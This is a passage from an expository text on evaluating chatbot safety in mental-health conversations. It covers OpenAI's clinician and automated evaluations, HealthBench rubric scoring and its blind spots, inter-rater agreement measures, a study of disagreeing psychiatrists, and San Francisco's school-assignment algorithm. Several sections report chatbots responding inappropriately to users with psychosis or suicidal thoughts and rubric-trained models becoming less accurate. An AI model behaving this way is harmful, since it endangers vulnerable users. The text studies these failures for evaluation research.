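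More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary-care practitioners helped OpenAI by writing ideal responses, analysing the model's responses, rating the safety of responses from different models, or giving general advice. OpenAI says each person did one or more of these tasks, but it doesn't say how many people did each one, so some may have contributed far more than others.

In the five steps, outside review comes after OpenAI has mapped the harms and begun measuring them. Reviewers can correct entries on the map fairly easily but may not notice omissions. OpenAI says clinicians endorsed the choice of areas. It had also worked with clinicians before, including in the 2024 policy workshops, so some of their ideas may have influenced the first step.

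### What the clinicians found

Psychiatrists and psychologists compared the updated model's answers in difficult conversations with those of GPT-4o, an older model. They found that the updated model gave 39% fewer undesired answers about psychosis, mania and similar problems (*n* = 677), 52% fewer about self-harm and suicide (*n* = 630), and 42% fewer about emotional reliance (*n* = 507). OpenAI says the experts reviewed more than 1,800 responses, which matches the three samples' total of 1,814.

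These are relative reductions, and the company doesn't give the rates behind them. A 39% reduction could mean that undesired answers fell from 50 in 100 to about 30, or from 10 to about 6. The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time. Still, this is the stronger half of the evidence, because clinicians read the answers.

### What the automated tests found

The automated tests compared the October model with the 15 August version of GPT-5. A language model graded their answers to more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of three areas. The share of answers that matched the company's desired behaviour rose from 27% to 92% for psychosis, mania and similar problems, from 77% to 91% for self-harm and suicide, and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance.

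The two sets of results should not be combined, because they had different baselines, judges and, as far as one can tell, conversations. Combining them also gives an implausible answer. In August, OpenAI said that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer "non-ideal" responses than GPT-4o in mental-health emergencies. So for every 100 bad responses from GPT-4o, the August GPT-5 would give about 75. In the automated test on psychosis and mania, non-compliant answers then fell from 73% to 8%. The same proportional drop would reduce the 75 to about 8, a 92% improvement on GPT-4o, whereas the clinicians found a 39% improvement.

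The measures may differ. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives nearly identical figures for psychosis and mania (27.3% and 92.6%), but describes them as the share of responses that company policy doesn't forbid. A psychiatrist might still not want a patient to read a response that the policy allows.

OpenAI also built the new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so, as it says, the old model's low score does not represent ordinary use. The tests are therefore good at showing whether old faults are gone but poor at finding new ones. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison complained that the company gives "vanishingly little detail" about what they contain.

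In a third set of figures, from real traffic, OpenAI estimates that non-compliant responses fell by 65 to 80%. The relevant conversations are hard to find. The company estimates that 0.01% of messages, or 100 in a million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a detector found 90 of those and wrongly flagged one in every thousand of the others, it would flag about 1,090 messages, of which only about 8% would be real cases. Small changes in the detector could then change the estimated reduction considerably.

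OpenAI defined the desired behaviour, trained the model towards it and graded the result. High automated scores therefore show that the training produced the behaviour OpenAI wanted, but not whether that behaviour is right. The clinicians' comparison is a partial check, although OpenAI recruited the clinicians and published only a summary of their ratings.

### Risk that builds up over a conversation

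A question about a medicine may be harmless by itself but worrying after an hour of messages about hopelessness. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes further training for such cases. It also introduces "safety summaries", short notes that a separate model writes about earlier warning signs. ChatGPT can use these notes in a later conversation if there is a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a summary, how long to use it and how much earlier context to include.

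In OpenAI's tests of long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. When the warning signs were spread over several conversations, the improvements on GPT-5.5 Instant were 39% and 52%, respectively. OpenAI doesn't say whether these are relative increases or percentage points, so readers can't tell how often the model still fails.

The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. Someone who once discussed a friend's suicide attempt wouldn't want a summary that records the attempt as her own. When the company added summaries to ordinary chats, it found no meaningful difference in users' preferences. That is reassuring about everyday quality, but it doesn't show how inaccurate summaries affect the people they describe.

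OpenAI now also tests models with simulated users who adapt to the model's replies. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, the company's newest flagship model, did better on these tests than GPT-5.6 Sol. The score is the share of the model's messages that don't violate policy. A conversation with one dangerous message in 50 would therefore score 98%, even though that message might be the one that matters to the person reading it.

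### How HealthBench scores an answer

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests how well models handle health conversations. According to *Medmarks* (2026), which includes it in a collection of medical tests, 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote its rubrics. A language model generated most of the conversations from situations that physicians had listed.

A criterion can earn points or lose them. *TheraAgent* (2026), a paper on treatment planning that uses the test, gives the scoring rule: divide the points an answer obtains by the most it could have obtained. Here is an invented rubric for the patient with chest pain:

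| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tells the patient to call an ambulance now | +10 | Yes | Yes |
| Says so before asking or explaining anything | +6 | No | Yes |
| Says in plain words that it may be the heart | +4 | Yes | Yes |
| Says the pain is probably harmless | −8 | Yes | No |

A reply can earn at most 10 + 6 + 4 = 20 points. Reply A scores (10 + 4 − 8)/20 = 0.3, and Reply B scores 20/20 = 1. The points reflect the physicians' view that false reassurance is worse than putting the ambulance second, and a cardiologist who disagreed could change them.

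GPT-4.1 grades answers by deciding whether they meet each criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed the 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians that OpenAI released for checking this grading. The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time. OpenAI therefore used the macro F1 score, which averages performance on "met" and "not met". That grader would score about 0.44, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.709.

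The grader agreed with the physicians roughly as well as they agreed with one another, and they disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. *Health-SCORE* (2026), which uses the same grader, reports that it matched or beat the average physician in five of the test's seven themes. A small check in *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, was a little less favourable. On 52 of the original cases, its English-language graders scored about 0.67 for agreement with physicians, compared with 0.728 between physicians.

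So the grader seems good enough for comparing models. However, the 60,896 judgements concern 34 criteria that apply to many conversations, such as whether a reply refers an emergency correctly. The judgements don't show how well the grader applies a criterion that a physician wrote for a single conversation.

### Errors that rubrics miss

If Reply B also told the patient to swallow ten aspirin tablets while waiting for the ambulance, it would still score 1, because no criterion mentions aspirin.

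*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether grading with rubrics catches medical errors. The researchers had a model insert one error, such as a wrong dose or a missed drug interaction, into each of a set of answers written by o3, an OpenAI model, and leave the rest unchanged. They then graded both versions with the same rubric. On HealthBench and two similar tests, the score often didn't change. In one example, a dose a hundred times too high made no noticeable difference to the score. Twelve clinical reviewers checked a sample of 117 pairs, and in 80% of their reviews judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

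Criteria that named a specific fact caught the most errors. In a separate experiment with rubrics written by a language model, removing those criteria raised the share of tied scores on the hardest cases from 3.6% to 39%. Adding criteria for known types of error helped too, but someone has to predict the error first, and the added criteria also flagged some of the original answers. Checking answers against retrieved medical sources caught some errors that the rubrics missed.

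Errors that a rubric misses do more harm when developers train a model on rubric scores, because the training doesn't penalize them. Farrow and colleagues cite work in which such training made answers more complete but less accurate. A physician reading the whole reply would presumably notice the ten tablets immediately, which is a good reason to have experts read some replies as well as using rubrics.

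### Newer versions and current scores

HealthBench Professional uses questions from clinicians instead of patients. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes it as 525 cases, each with its own rubric from physicians. OpenAI now recommends it over the original HealthBench. It thinks the best models are approaching a "noise ceiling" on the original, beyond which a higher score may not mean a better model.

Long answers tend to score higher because each extra sentence is another chance to meet a criterion. OpenAI now subtracts points for length, and on HealthBench Professional the penalty is 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so its score drops by about 3.5 points, from 68.2 out of 100 to 64.7. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 60.5 after the same adjustment. On the original HealthBench, the two are much closer, at 58.3 and 57.0.

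Physicians keep adding to the material behind such tests. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) says they have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses and that the company turns their feedback into rubrics. It also describes a comparison in which physicians wrote replies with unlimited time and internet access, but no AI. A separate panel of physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant's replies higher. The result is impressive for written answers, but the panel didn't assess what happened to any patient. The physicians who wrote replies also couldn't examine anyone, so the comparison left out a large part of their skill.

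### Tests by outsiders

A developer could find out what the clinicians contributed by training two copies of a model, one with their input and one without, and having outside clinicians compare the results blind. The independent studies compare finished models, which also differ in many other ways.

Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested three OpenAI models on 14 conversations scripted by a clinical psychologist, running each conversation five times per model. Scores for recognising a crisis rose from 8.41 out of 10 for GPT-4o to 9.20 for GPT-5-mini. In a conversation with a minor who was harming herself, GPT-4o scored 3.6 during the early disclosures, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. But scores for avoiding harmful or unqualified advice dropped from 9.70 to 9.28, and in a conversation about panic attacks from 9.68 to 7.64. Empathy scores hardly changed,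 although many users had complained that the newer models were cold.

One would expect this pattern if developers trained hard on missed crises and paid less attention to overconfident advice. The evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers graded the replies with their own automated tool and didn't test the ChatGPT model that OpenAI updated in October.

Newer models also did better in other tests, though they still had weaknesses. *Between Help and Harm*, published in a mental-health journal in 2026, found GPT-5-nano considerably safer in a crisis than GPT-4o-mini, but found that risks persisted. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), 76.4% of GPT-5's replies improved the situation at the first signs of distress, compared with 93.0% at a later and more severe stage. Early signs are harder to recognise, and a clinician's experience would probably help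 most there.

In another study, a simulated user with a delusion talked to several models for up to 116 turns. 404 Media reports that GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini were the riskiest, while GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did better. Claude's result shows that a model can be safer without OpenAI's particular process.

*Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* tested three versions of ChatGPT on 79 messages containing signs of psychosis and 79 ordinary ones. Clinicians rated the replies without knowing which version had produced them. Psychiatric News reports that all three versions often responded inappropriately to the psychotic messages. The researchers ran the test on 28 and 29 August 2025, so the results don't cover the October update, but they would make a good baseline if someone repeated the test.

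There is much less evidence from real users. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) examined the usual test sets and 20,000 real conversations with Ash, Slingshot AI's mental-health chatbot. They argue that nobody knows how closely test messages resemble what real users write, which applies to nearly every result above. But four of the six authors work for Slingshot, so the study has the same weakness as OpenAI's.

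*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* searched a US medical centre's records for people whose psychosis had worsened after they used a chatbot. These cases were most common among patients in their first episode, and many occurred after the release of GPT-4o. The study can't show that the chatbot caused the harm, and the researchers recommend that future studies include the patients' chat logs.

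## What should a team do when experts disagree?

The clinicians who judged ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time, and some of that agreement would have happened by chance. A team should find out how much before it combines experts' verdicts. It also needs to know why the experts differ, because averaging can reduce the effect of careless mistakes but can't settle a disagreement about what a chatbot ought to do.

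### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two people give the same verdict. Suppose two nurses each read 200 of the hospital's draft replies and accept or reject them. Both accept 135, both reject 15, and they disagree on the other 50, with each nurse accepting 25 that the other rejects. They agree on 150 of the 200, so their raw agreement is 75%.

But each nurse accepted 160 replies, or 80%. If they had accepted 80% at random without reading anything, both would have accepted 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and both would have rejected 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would have agreed on 68%. Chance-corrected measures remove this part:

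(observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

For the nurses, this gives (0.75 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.22, which is weak. If each nurse had accepted half the replies, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 75% agreement would have given 0.5. Cohen's kappa is calculated this way for two raters. Krippendorff's alpha uses the same scale, but it can handle more raters and treat small disagreements as less serious than large ones. A negative value on either measure means the raters agreed less than they would by chance.

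OpenAI doesn't report what share of answers its clinicians called undesirable, so outsiders can't correct the agreement rate for chance. If the share was about half, agreement of 71 to 77% gives a corrected score of 0.42 to 0.54. If the clinicians gave one of the two verdicts 80% of the time, the score is only 0.09 to 0.28. The company calls the reliability "fair", but that label covers different ranges on different scales. It also doesn't explain in its announcement how it counted answers when the clinicians disagreed, which could change the improvements it reports.

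HealthBench's physicians agreed about 77.5% of the time, but their agreement looks weaker after the same correction. With the figures from Borgohain and Mariathas, it comes to roughly 0.36, because the physicians marked most criteria as met.

For ratings on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the things people rate. If *v* is the variance between answers, *s* the variance that arises because some raters are stricter than others, and *e* everything else, then

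ICC = *v*/(*v* + *s* + *e*).

Suppose one nurse rates three replies 3, 4 and 5, and another rates them 1, 2 and 3. Then *v* is 1, *s* is 2 and *e* is 0, so the ICC is 1/3, even though both nurses put the replies in the same order. Another version of the ICC leaves out *s* and gives 1.

*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) used both versions of the ICC to compare language models with human experts as judges of emotional-support replies. GPT-4o ranked nine sources of replies for empathy much as the experts did (0.84 without *s*), but it gave scores about 0.8 points higher, so the full ICC was only 0.29. The higher scores aren't a problem for a team that just wants the best reply, but a team that releases everything rated above 4 could release replies that experts would rate below 4.

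### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested whether psychiatrists agree closely enough for developers to treat their ratings as correct answers. The researchers wrote 90 messages from imaginary users, on subjects ranging from suicidal thoughts to ADHD. They varied how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. One user writes that he is drinking far more than ever, while another says only that his after-work routine has become more elaborate. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered all 90 messages.

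Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going over the scales and comparing practice ratings. They then rated all 360 answers from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors, without knowing which model wrote each answer.

| Factor | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three | Krippendorff's alpha |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
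| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

Jafari and colleagues treat an ICC below 0.40 as poor, and the single-rater ICC was well below that for every factor. For all factors combined it was 0.269, so about 27% of the variation in ratings came from differences between the answers.

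The three psychiatrists disagreed most on subjects where mistakes could do the most damage. Their ratings differed from the group's mean by an average of 0.60 points for answers about suicide, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD. The paper calls suicide and self-harm the most disputed subjects, although by its own figures, they disagreed slightly more about answers that might reinforce hallucinations than about suicide. The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but small, at 0.14 points, and the psychiatrists disagreed a good deal on every subject.

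The psychiatrists also disagreed about different things depending on the model. They disagreed most about boundaries in GPT-5's answers, and about how severe the harm might be in Claude's answers. A team that measures agreement on one model's answers therefore can't assume that experts will agree as much on the next model's.

### Three outlooks

The researchers interviewed each psychiatrist afterwards. Psychiatrist A put safety first and was content with most harmless answers, even if they did little else. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and said a safe answer could be "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat". Psychiatrist C thought about users' cultures and circumstances, which a chatbot can't observe. C was the strictest overall, with ratings averaging 3.64, compared with 3.76 for B and 4.19 for A.

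The experts disagreed most about boundaries, the factor covering how clearly an answer states the chatbot's limits. C wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional, and gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that A rated 4.

This difference in standards is enough to produce a negative alpha. If A gave every answer a 4 and C gave every answer a 2, they would never agree, but two ratings drawn at random from all the ratings would match half the time. Alpha would then be (0 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = −1. Because alpha can be negative even when nobody ranks the answers in opposite orders, the negative figure alone doesn't establish Jafari and colleagues' claim that when one psychiatrist scored an answer high on boundaries, the others scored it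 low.

The researchers conclude that the disagreement came from coherent clinical outlooks rather than misunderstanding. The interviews support this for boundaries, but the rating scale also added to the disagreement. A score of 4 required a "clear role statement", which favours C's reading. A score of 2 meant that the answer had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment, so an answer with only one of these faults didn't fit the description. If the researchers had asked separately whether each answer included a statement that it came from an AI, A and C would presumably have agreed that most didn't, and disagreed only about whether that mattered.

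The harm ratings are harder to interpret because the paper's account of them contradicts the published scale. On that scale, 5 means no foreseeable harm, so C, who averaged over 4.7 on both harm factors, saw less danger than A or B. The paper says C saw more danger, and takes this as a sign of a unified outlook. If the psychiatrists were also unsure which end of the scale meant harm, some of their disagreement came from misunderstanding the scale.

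### What three raters can show

Three people are enough to show that qualified psychiatrists can disagree this much after training on the same scales. Jafari and colleagues claim little more than that, and they call for studies with other panels. Because only one psychiatrist represented each outlook, nobody can tell whether C's ratings reflect culturally informed psychiatry or C's personal judgment. The interviews also came after the ratings, so the psychiatrists may have made their choices sound more principled in hindsight. Nobody rated the same answer twice, so some of the disagreement may come from individual psychiatrists being inconsistent, like the people who changed their minds about which patient should get a kidney.

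The ICC also depends on how much the answers vary in quality. If all four models write decent answers, ordinary disagreement between raters outweighs the small differences in quality. Adding some terrible answers would raise the ICC even if the psychiatrists judged exactly as before. The low figures therefore show that these ratings were poor at distinguishing one modern chatbot's answer from another's, which is what developers often want to use them for, but not that psychiatrists would fail to recognise a dangerous answer.

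Psychiatrists normally know a patient's history and can ask questions, but here they had only one message and one answer. B had to imagine the person receiving the answer, and said, "I might imagine a different person than you do." If A pictured a teenager living with her parents and C pictured a man who had just moved to a new country, they could give different ratings without disagreeing about how to treat either patient.

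That makes the study an unfair test of psychiatrists but a fairer test of how developers collect feedback, because annotators often judge isolated answers, and a chatbot may know no more about the user than they do. Knowing the patient wouldn't eliminate disagreement. In field trials of DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, clinicians' agreement on diagnoses (kappa) ranged from 0.20 to 0.78, depending on the disorder.

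### Can better instructions fix it?

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher agreement on one of the subjects that had divided the psychiatrists. The researchers had language models play users with various levels of suicide risk in 90 conversations of up to 20 turns each with general-purpose chatbots. Three clinicians from a group of six rated each conversation on five aspects of safety as best practice, suboptimal, high potential for harm or not relevant.

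Two clinicians gave the same rating 83% of the time. Because they used all four ratings fairly often, they would have agreed only about 28% of the time by chance. Agreement corrected for chance is therefore (0.83 − 0.28)/(1 − 0.28), or about 0.76. The paper's more exact alpha is 0.77.

Seeing whole conversations may have helped the clinicians agree, but the rating form probably helped more. It had 30 specific items with definitions, and the clinicians received training before using it and general feedback after every 30 conversations. The form also settled the point on which A and C disagreed, by counting a chatbot's failure to tell the user it is an AI as suboptimal but not potentially harmful. The clinicians therefore had to agree only on whether a chatbot had followed the rule, which is easier than agreeing on the rule. They also all worked for Spring Health, the company behind the test,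 and may have shared its habits. Even so, their most common disagreement was between a rating of best practice and a rating of high potential for harm.

Jafari and colleagues are wary of more training because experts may conform to the group instead of giving their own judgement. That is a serious problem if the team wants to learn what psychiatrists think, but it matters much less if the team wants to know whether the chatbot follows an existing policy. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a related suggestion that asking for expert opinion, instead of checking answers against clinical guidelines, may increase disagreement. A team should therefore make its instructions as precise as it can, but only after someone has decided what the instructions should require.

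### One message, three replies

Suppose a patient writes to the hospital's chatbot, "I can't see the point of anything any more." The team drafts three replies and asks three experts, whose outlooks resemble the psychiatrists', to rate them. The ratings in this example are invented.

| Reply | Safety-first | Engagement-centred | Culturally informed | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number: gives a crisis line and stops | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2.3 |
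| Question: asks directly about suicide, then gives the crisis line | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3.7 |
| Reminder: says it is an AI and not a professional, gives the crisis line and asks who is nearby | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4.0 |

The chatbot's behaviour then depends on what the team does with the ratings:

| What the team does | What the chatbot learns to send |
| --- | --- |
| Averages the ratings | The reminder |
| Lets the experts vote for the best reply | The question |
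| Keeps only replies that all three rated the same | Nothing new, so it carries on as before |
| Models each expert separately | The question or the reminder, depending on whose predicted rating counts |
| Has the experts discuss the replies | Perhaps a new reply with both the question and the reminder |
| Asks an accountable body to decide | The reply that fits the body's rule |

The reminder has the highest average rating, although only one expert likes it best. This result depends on how the experts use the scale. If the culturally informed expert had given the question a 3 instead of a 1, the question would have averaged 4.3 and ranked first.

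Jafari and colleagues object that an average may not represent any expert's clinical judgement. The question's average of 3.7, for example, makes it look like a fairly good reply, although two experts thought it excellent and one thought it terrible. Still, a hospital might reasonably prefer a compromise that every expert can accept, such as the reminder, which is the only reply that nobody rated below 3. The problem with averaging by habit is that the team adopts the compromise without anyone deciding to.

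Adding experts makes an average more stable. If one rater's ICC is *r*, the average of *k* similar raters has an ICC of *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With the psychiatrists' overall ICC of 0.269, it would take nine raters to reach 0.75, which Jafari and colleagues call excellent. For boundaries it would take 32. But a stable average can still be a poor policy, because it depends on who is recruited. A panel of 32 psychiatrists would produce a steady, lenient standard if most of them thought like A, and a steady, strict one if most thought like C.

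A majority vote has the same weakness. The question wins by two votes to one, but replacing the engagement-centred expert with another culturally informed one would probably reverse the result. Voting makes more sense when the dissenter has missed something. Bentley and colleagues used it for the 113 of 450 ratings on which the clinicians split two to one. A psychologist's rating settled the only three-way split.

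### Leaving out the hard cases

A team can discard the samples that experts rate differently, so it doesn't have to combine their ratings. In *MentalHospital*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained five small language models to grade how well other models interview, diagnose and plan treatment for simulated psychiatric patients. To test the graders, they had three experts rate each sample independently and kept only the samples to which all three gave the same score. The graders matched the experts' score exactly 79% of the time.

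This is a good test of whether the graders can reproduce clear judgements, but it doesn't show how they handle disputed ones, where a hospital would most want to check them. Disputed cases still influenced the training. Five language models first scored each training sample, and where too few of them agreed, a clinician picked the judgement that seemed best. The graders therefore learned from one clinician's choice on those samples. Other clinicians might have chosen differently, but the test left out the cases most likely to show this.

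A team can keep disputed cases without treating them as having one right answer. *AcuityBench* (2026) tests whether models recognise how urgently a patient needs care. It uses physicians' agreement to separate clear cases from ambiguous ones, then scores models on whether they get the clear cases right and how well they reflect the physicians' uncertainty about the rest. If doctors split evenly over whether a message is urgent, the hospital's software should probably mark it as uncertain and pass it to a nurse.

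Jafari and colleagues also recommend treating disagreement as a reason for more cautious behaviour or human review. That suits the patient who can't see the point of anything, but human review takes staff, and nurses would have to read a quarter of all messages if experts disagreed about that many.

### Keeping the outlooks apart

A team can keep the experts' views separate by training a model to predict how each expert would rate a new reply. In one such method, jury learning, the team then chooses whose predicted votes count. The food charity similarly built a model of each participant and combined their rankings with a Borda count. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their outlook before they start and storing their ratings under that outlook.

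This keeps the disagreement visible and lets a team choose the outlook that fits the use. A crisis line, for example, could give more weight to clinicians whose approach suits its callers. This is harder with a general chatbot, because the team can't predict whether the next user will be in danger or just curious about coping strategies. If only one expert represents each outlook, a model of "the culturally informed view" would reflect only one psychiatrist's views.

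### Discussion and decision

Jafari and colleagues doubt that discussion can resolve such disputes, since one expert would have to abandon a clinical philosophy and there may be no correct answer. This seems too pessimistic when experts object to only part of a reply, because discussion could reveal a compromise that the ratings don't show. In the invented case, the culturally informed expert might not object to asking directly about suicide, and might rate the question a 5 if an added sentence disclosed that it came from an AI. The engagement-centred expert might accept that sentence if it came at the end.

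Discussion can also hide a disagreement if people are too polite to object, as may have happened in the PolicyPad trial. The team should therefore collect ratings before and after the experts talk, and keep both sets. If an expert's rating changes, the team can ask whether a colleague's argument persuaded her or she just got tired of objecting.

Some disputes will remain, and more clinical knowledge may not settle them. Frequent reminders that a chatbot isn't a professional may drive away people who have nobody else to talk to. Without the reminders, other people may rely on the chatbot as they would on a therapist. Jafari and colleagues point out that these harms fall on different groups, so choosing whose standard to use is a decision about fairness as well as medicine.

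Someone accountable for the consequences should make that decision. In the hospital, this might be a clinical ethics committee or the director responsible for patient safety. They would need to see the experts' reasons and the split ratings, because an average of 3.7 would hide that one expert found the reply unacceptable. They should also publish the rule with the main objection to it, so that a nurse who later sees patients leave the chatbot when the reminder appears knows whom to ask to change the rule.

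## Can experts speak for the people a system affects?

The hospital's ethics committee could hear three clinicians argue about how a chatbot should answer a patient in despair, yet never hear from a patient. The committee should listen to the clinicians because they can predict what each reply is likely to do and know what their profession would expect of a person who gave it. But this expertise doesn't entitle them to decide how much risk or irritation someone else should put up with.

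Medicine already distinguishes a doctor's expertise from a patient's values. A patient can refuse an operation without disputing the surgeon's figures, because he may care less about an extra year of life than about spending this one at home.

Software makes this harder because one rule applies to every patient. They can't each consent to a separate version, so someone has to choose for all of them. An elected school board has a mandate to make such choices, and voters can remove members who choose badly. A nurse on a design team has no such mandate, because the engineers invited her. The attorneys who warned that a virtual courtroom might expose a survivor's home were probably right, but no survivor had asked them to speak.

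### An algorithm for assigning school places

San Francisco's neighbourhoods are heavily segregated, so its schools would be too if every child attended the nearest one. In 2011 the San Francisco Unified School District (SFUSD) began using an algorithm that let families apply to any school in the city. The district hoped to reduce racial isolation, give all children fair access to good schools and make the process transparent. By 2018 many schools were more segregated than their neighbourhoods, and the school board voted to replace the system. In *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* (2021), Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi used value sensitive design to work out what had gone wrong.

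Each family ranks as many schools as it likes. If a school has too few places, siblings of current pupils get priority, followed by children from the areas with the lowest test scores. The district adapted its algorithm from one called Top Trading Cycles. Suppose two schools, North and South, have one place each. Ana has priority at North but prefers South, and Ben has priority at South but prefers North. The algorithm in effect lets them swap priorities, so both get their first choice. Cara, who has priority at neither school, would get no place however she ranked the schools.

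Economists liked this kind of algorithm because they could prove that no family gains by ranking schools dishonestly. Parents would therefore have no reason to spend time on tactics, and the district could explain any result. The proof is correct, but the district's hopes also depended on assumptions about families and schools:

| What the district wanted | What the design assumed | What the researchers found |
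| --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency and predictability | Families can find clear information and will trust the procedure. | None of the parents interviewed felt they clearly understood the algorithm, and some parents tried to game it. |
| Equity and diversity | All families can take part equally and can use any school they choose. | Time, language and transport limited families' choices, and different groups applied to different schools. |
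| Better schools | Parents judge quality accurately, and unpopular schools can improve to attract them. | Parents relied on reputation and test scores, and unpopular schools lacked the money to compete. |
| Community | Local schools have room for siblings and neighbours. | Some schools had too few places for the children living nearby. |

### What the researchers found

Robertson and colleagues read the district's policies, interviewed 13 parents and analysed 128 Reddit posts and comments by people who had used the system. They also examined the applications of 4,594 children due to start kindergarten in 2017.

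The applications show that a system can do well on its own measure and still disappoint. Of the children given priority because of where they lived, 96% got their first choice, compared with 58% of the others. Yet the prioritised children enrolled in schools where an average of 45.0% of third graders met the state's standard in English, compared with 57.2% for the other children. The average for schools in the prioritised children's own neighbourhoods was 31.6%, so the priority seems to have helped, but it closed only about half of the gap between those schools and the ones where the other children enrolled.

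One parent's story suggests why a first choice may not be the best school. She had no car and a child with special needs, and a district counsellor suggested a school three blocks uphill. The parent said she could never get her child there in the rain on a bad day. Unlike the economists, who were experts on matching rather than on schools, the counsellor worked with families and knew the district's special education services, but still did not account for the hill.

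The evidence that families gamed the system is weaker. Families without the neighbourhood priority ranked an average of 11.6 schools, compared with 5.5 for those with it, and Robertson and colleagues suggest that the difference may reflect strategy. But under this algorithm, a family that would accept twelve schools should list all twelve, so a long list need not be strategic. The researchers also acknowledge that families who were almost certain to get their first choice had little reason to write a long list.

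The study can't show that the algorithm caused the rise in segregation, because it doesn't compare San Francisco with a similar city that kept neighbourhood schools. Robertson and colleagues say they heard too little from the families the district most wanted to help. They recruited parents through email and Facebook groups, and all 12 who described their households had a degree or lived with someone who did. None of the 12 identified as Black.

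They also question the goal. In a matching algorithm, the ideal result is that everyone gets their first choice. The district could instead have put more money into schools in poor neighbourhoods so that children there had less need to leave, which no way of ranking applications can do. The district had already decided that school choice was the way to achieve fairness before anyone asked parents which schools they preferred.

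### The district tries again

In December 2020 the board approved a plan to limit each family to eight to ten schools in a zone. The San Francisco Examiner's *School board approves major overhaul of student assignment system* reports that parent advisory groups had asked for a delay. One of them, representing African American parents, wanted the district to define a good school before changing how it assigned students. The plan never took effect. The Frisc's *SFUSD replacement for stressful school lottery delayed again* attributes the delays first to the pandemic and then to a dispute over closing schools.

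On 13 October 2026 the board voted 5–2 for a different plan, which guarantees every child a place near home. Families could still apply elsewhere for certain programmes, such as language immersion. The board rejected an alternative that would also have guaranteed a local place but let families apply to any school with room. *SF School Board Approves New Neighborhood Enrollment Plan Limiting School Choice* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that 72% of nearly 3,000 people surveyed had said the alternative would meet their needs, compared with 48% for the plan the board chose.

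The vote only sets a direction. SFUSD (2026) says that the board will take its final vote on 13 April 2027 and that the new system will begin with children who enrol for 2028–29. Until then, the old algorithm stays in use.

Overruling the survey may be justified. Supporters of the plan argue that free choice helps families with the time to use it, while the schools they leave lose pupils and money. A survey of what suits each family doesn't measure those losses. But some of the families the plan is meant to help also object to it. In KALW's *The end of the San Francisco enrollment lottery* (2026), a mother from the city's southeast says schools there often lack counsellors and social workers, and she takes two buses to get her child to a school elsewhere. In 2017, about three-quarters of the children with neighbourhood priority enrolled outside the low-scoring areas. If the promised investment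 doesn't arrive, these families would lose most from staying local.

The board is elected, so it can at least claim a mandate. Parents who dislike the plan can vote against the members who supported it, but they never had a vote on the economists' assumptions. Three weeks after the board voted, one member who had supported the plan won re-election and one who had opposed it lost her seat. These results are weak evidence of what voters thought of school assignment, since *Tim Tung, Autumn Brown Garibay win final two S.F. school board seats* (Boehm, 2026) describes a race dominated by slates of candidates and heavy spending.

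### What trained raters see that users miss

San Francisco's parents knew things about their own lives that the designers had missed. But people can also fail to notice how a system is affecting them. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) tested this with replies to people in distress.

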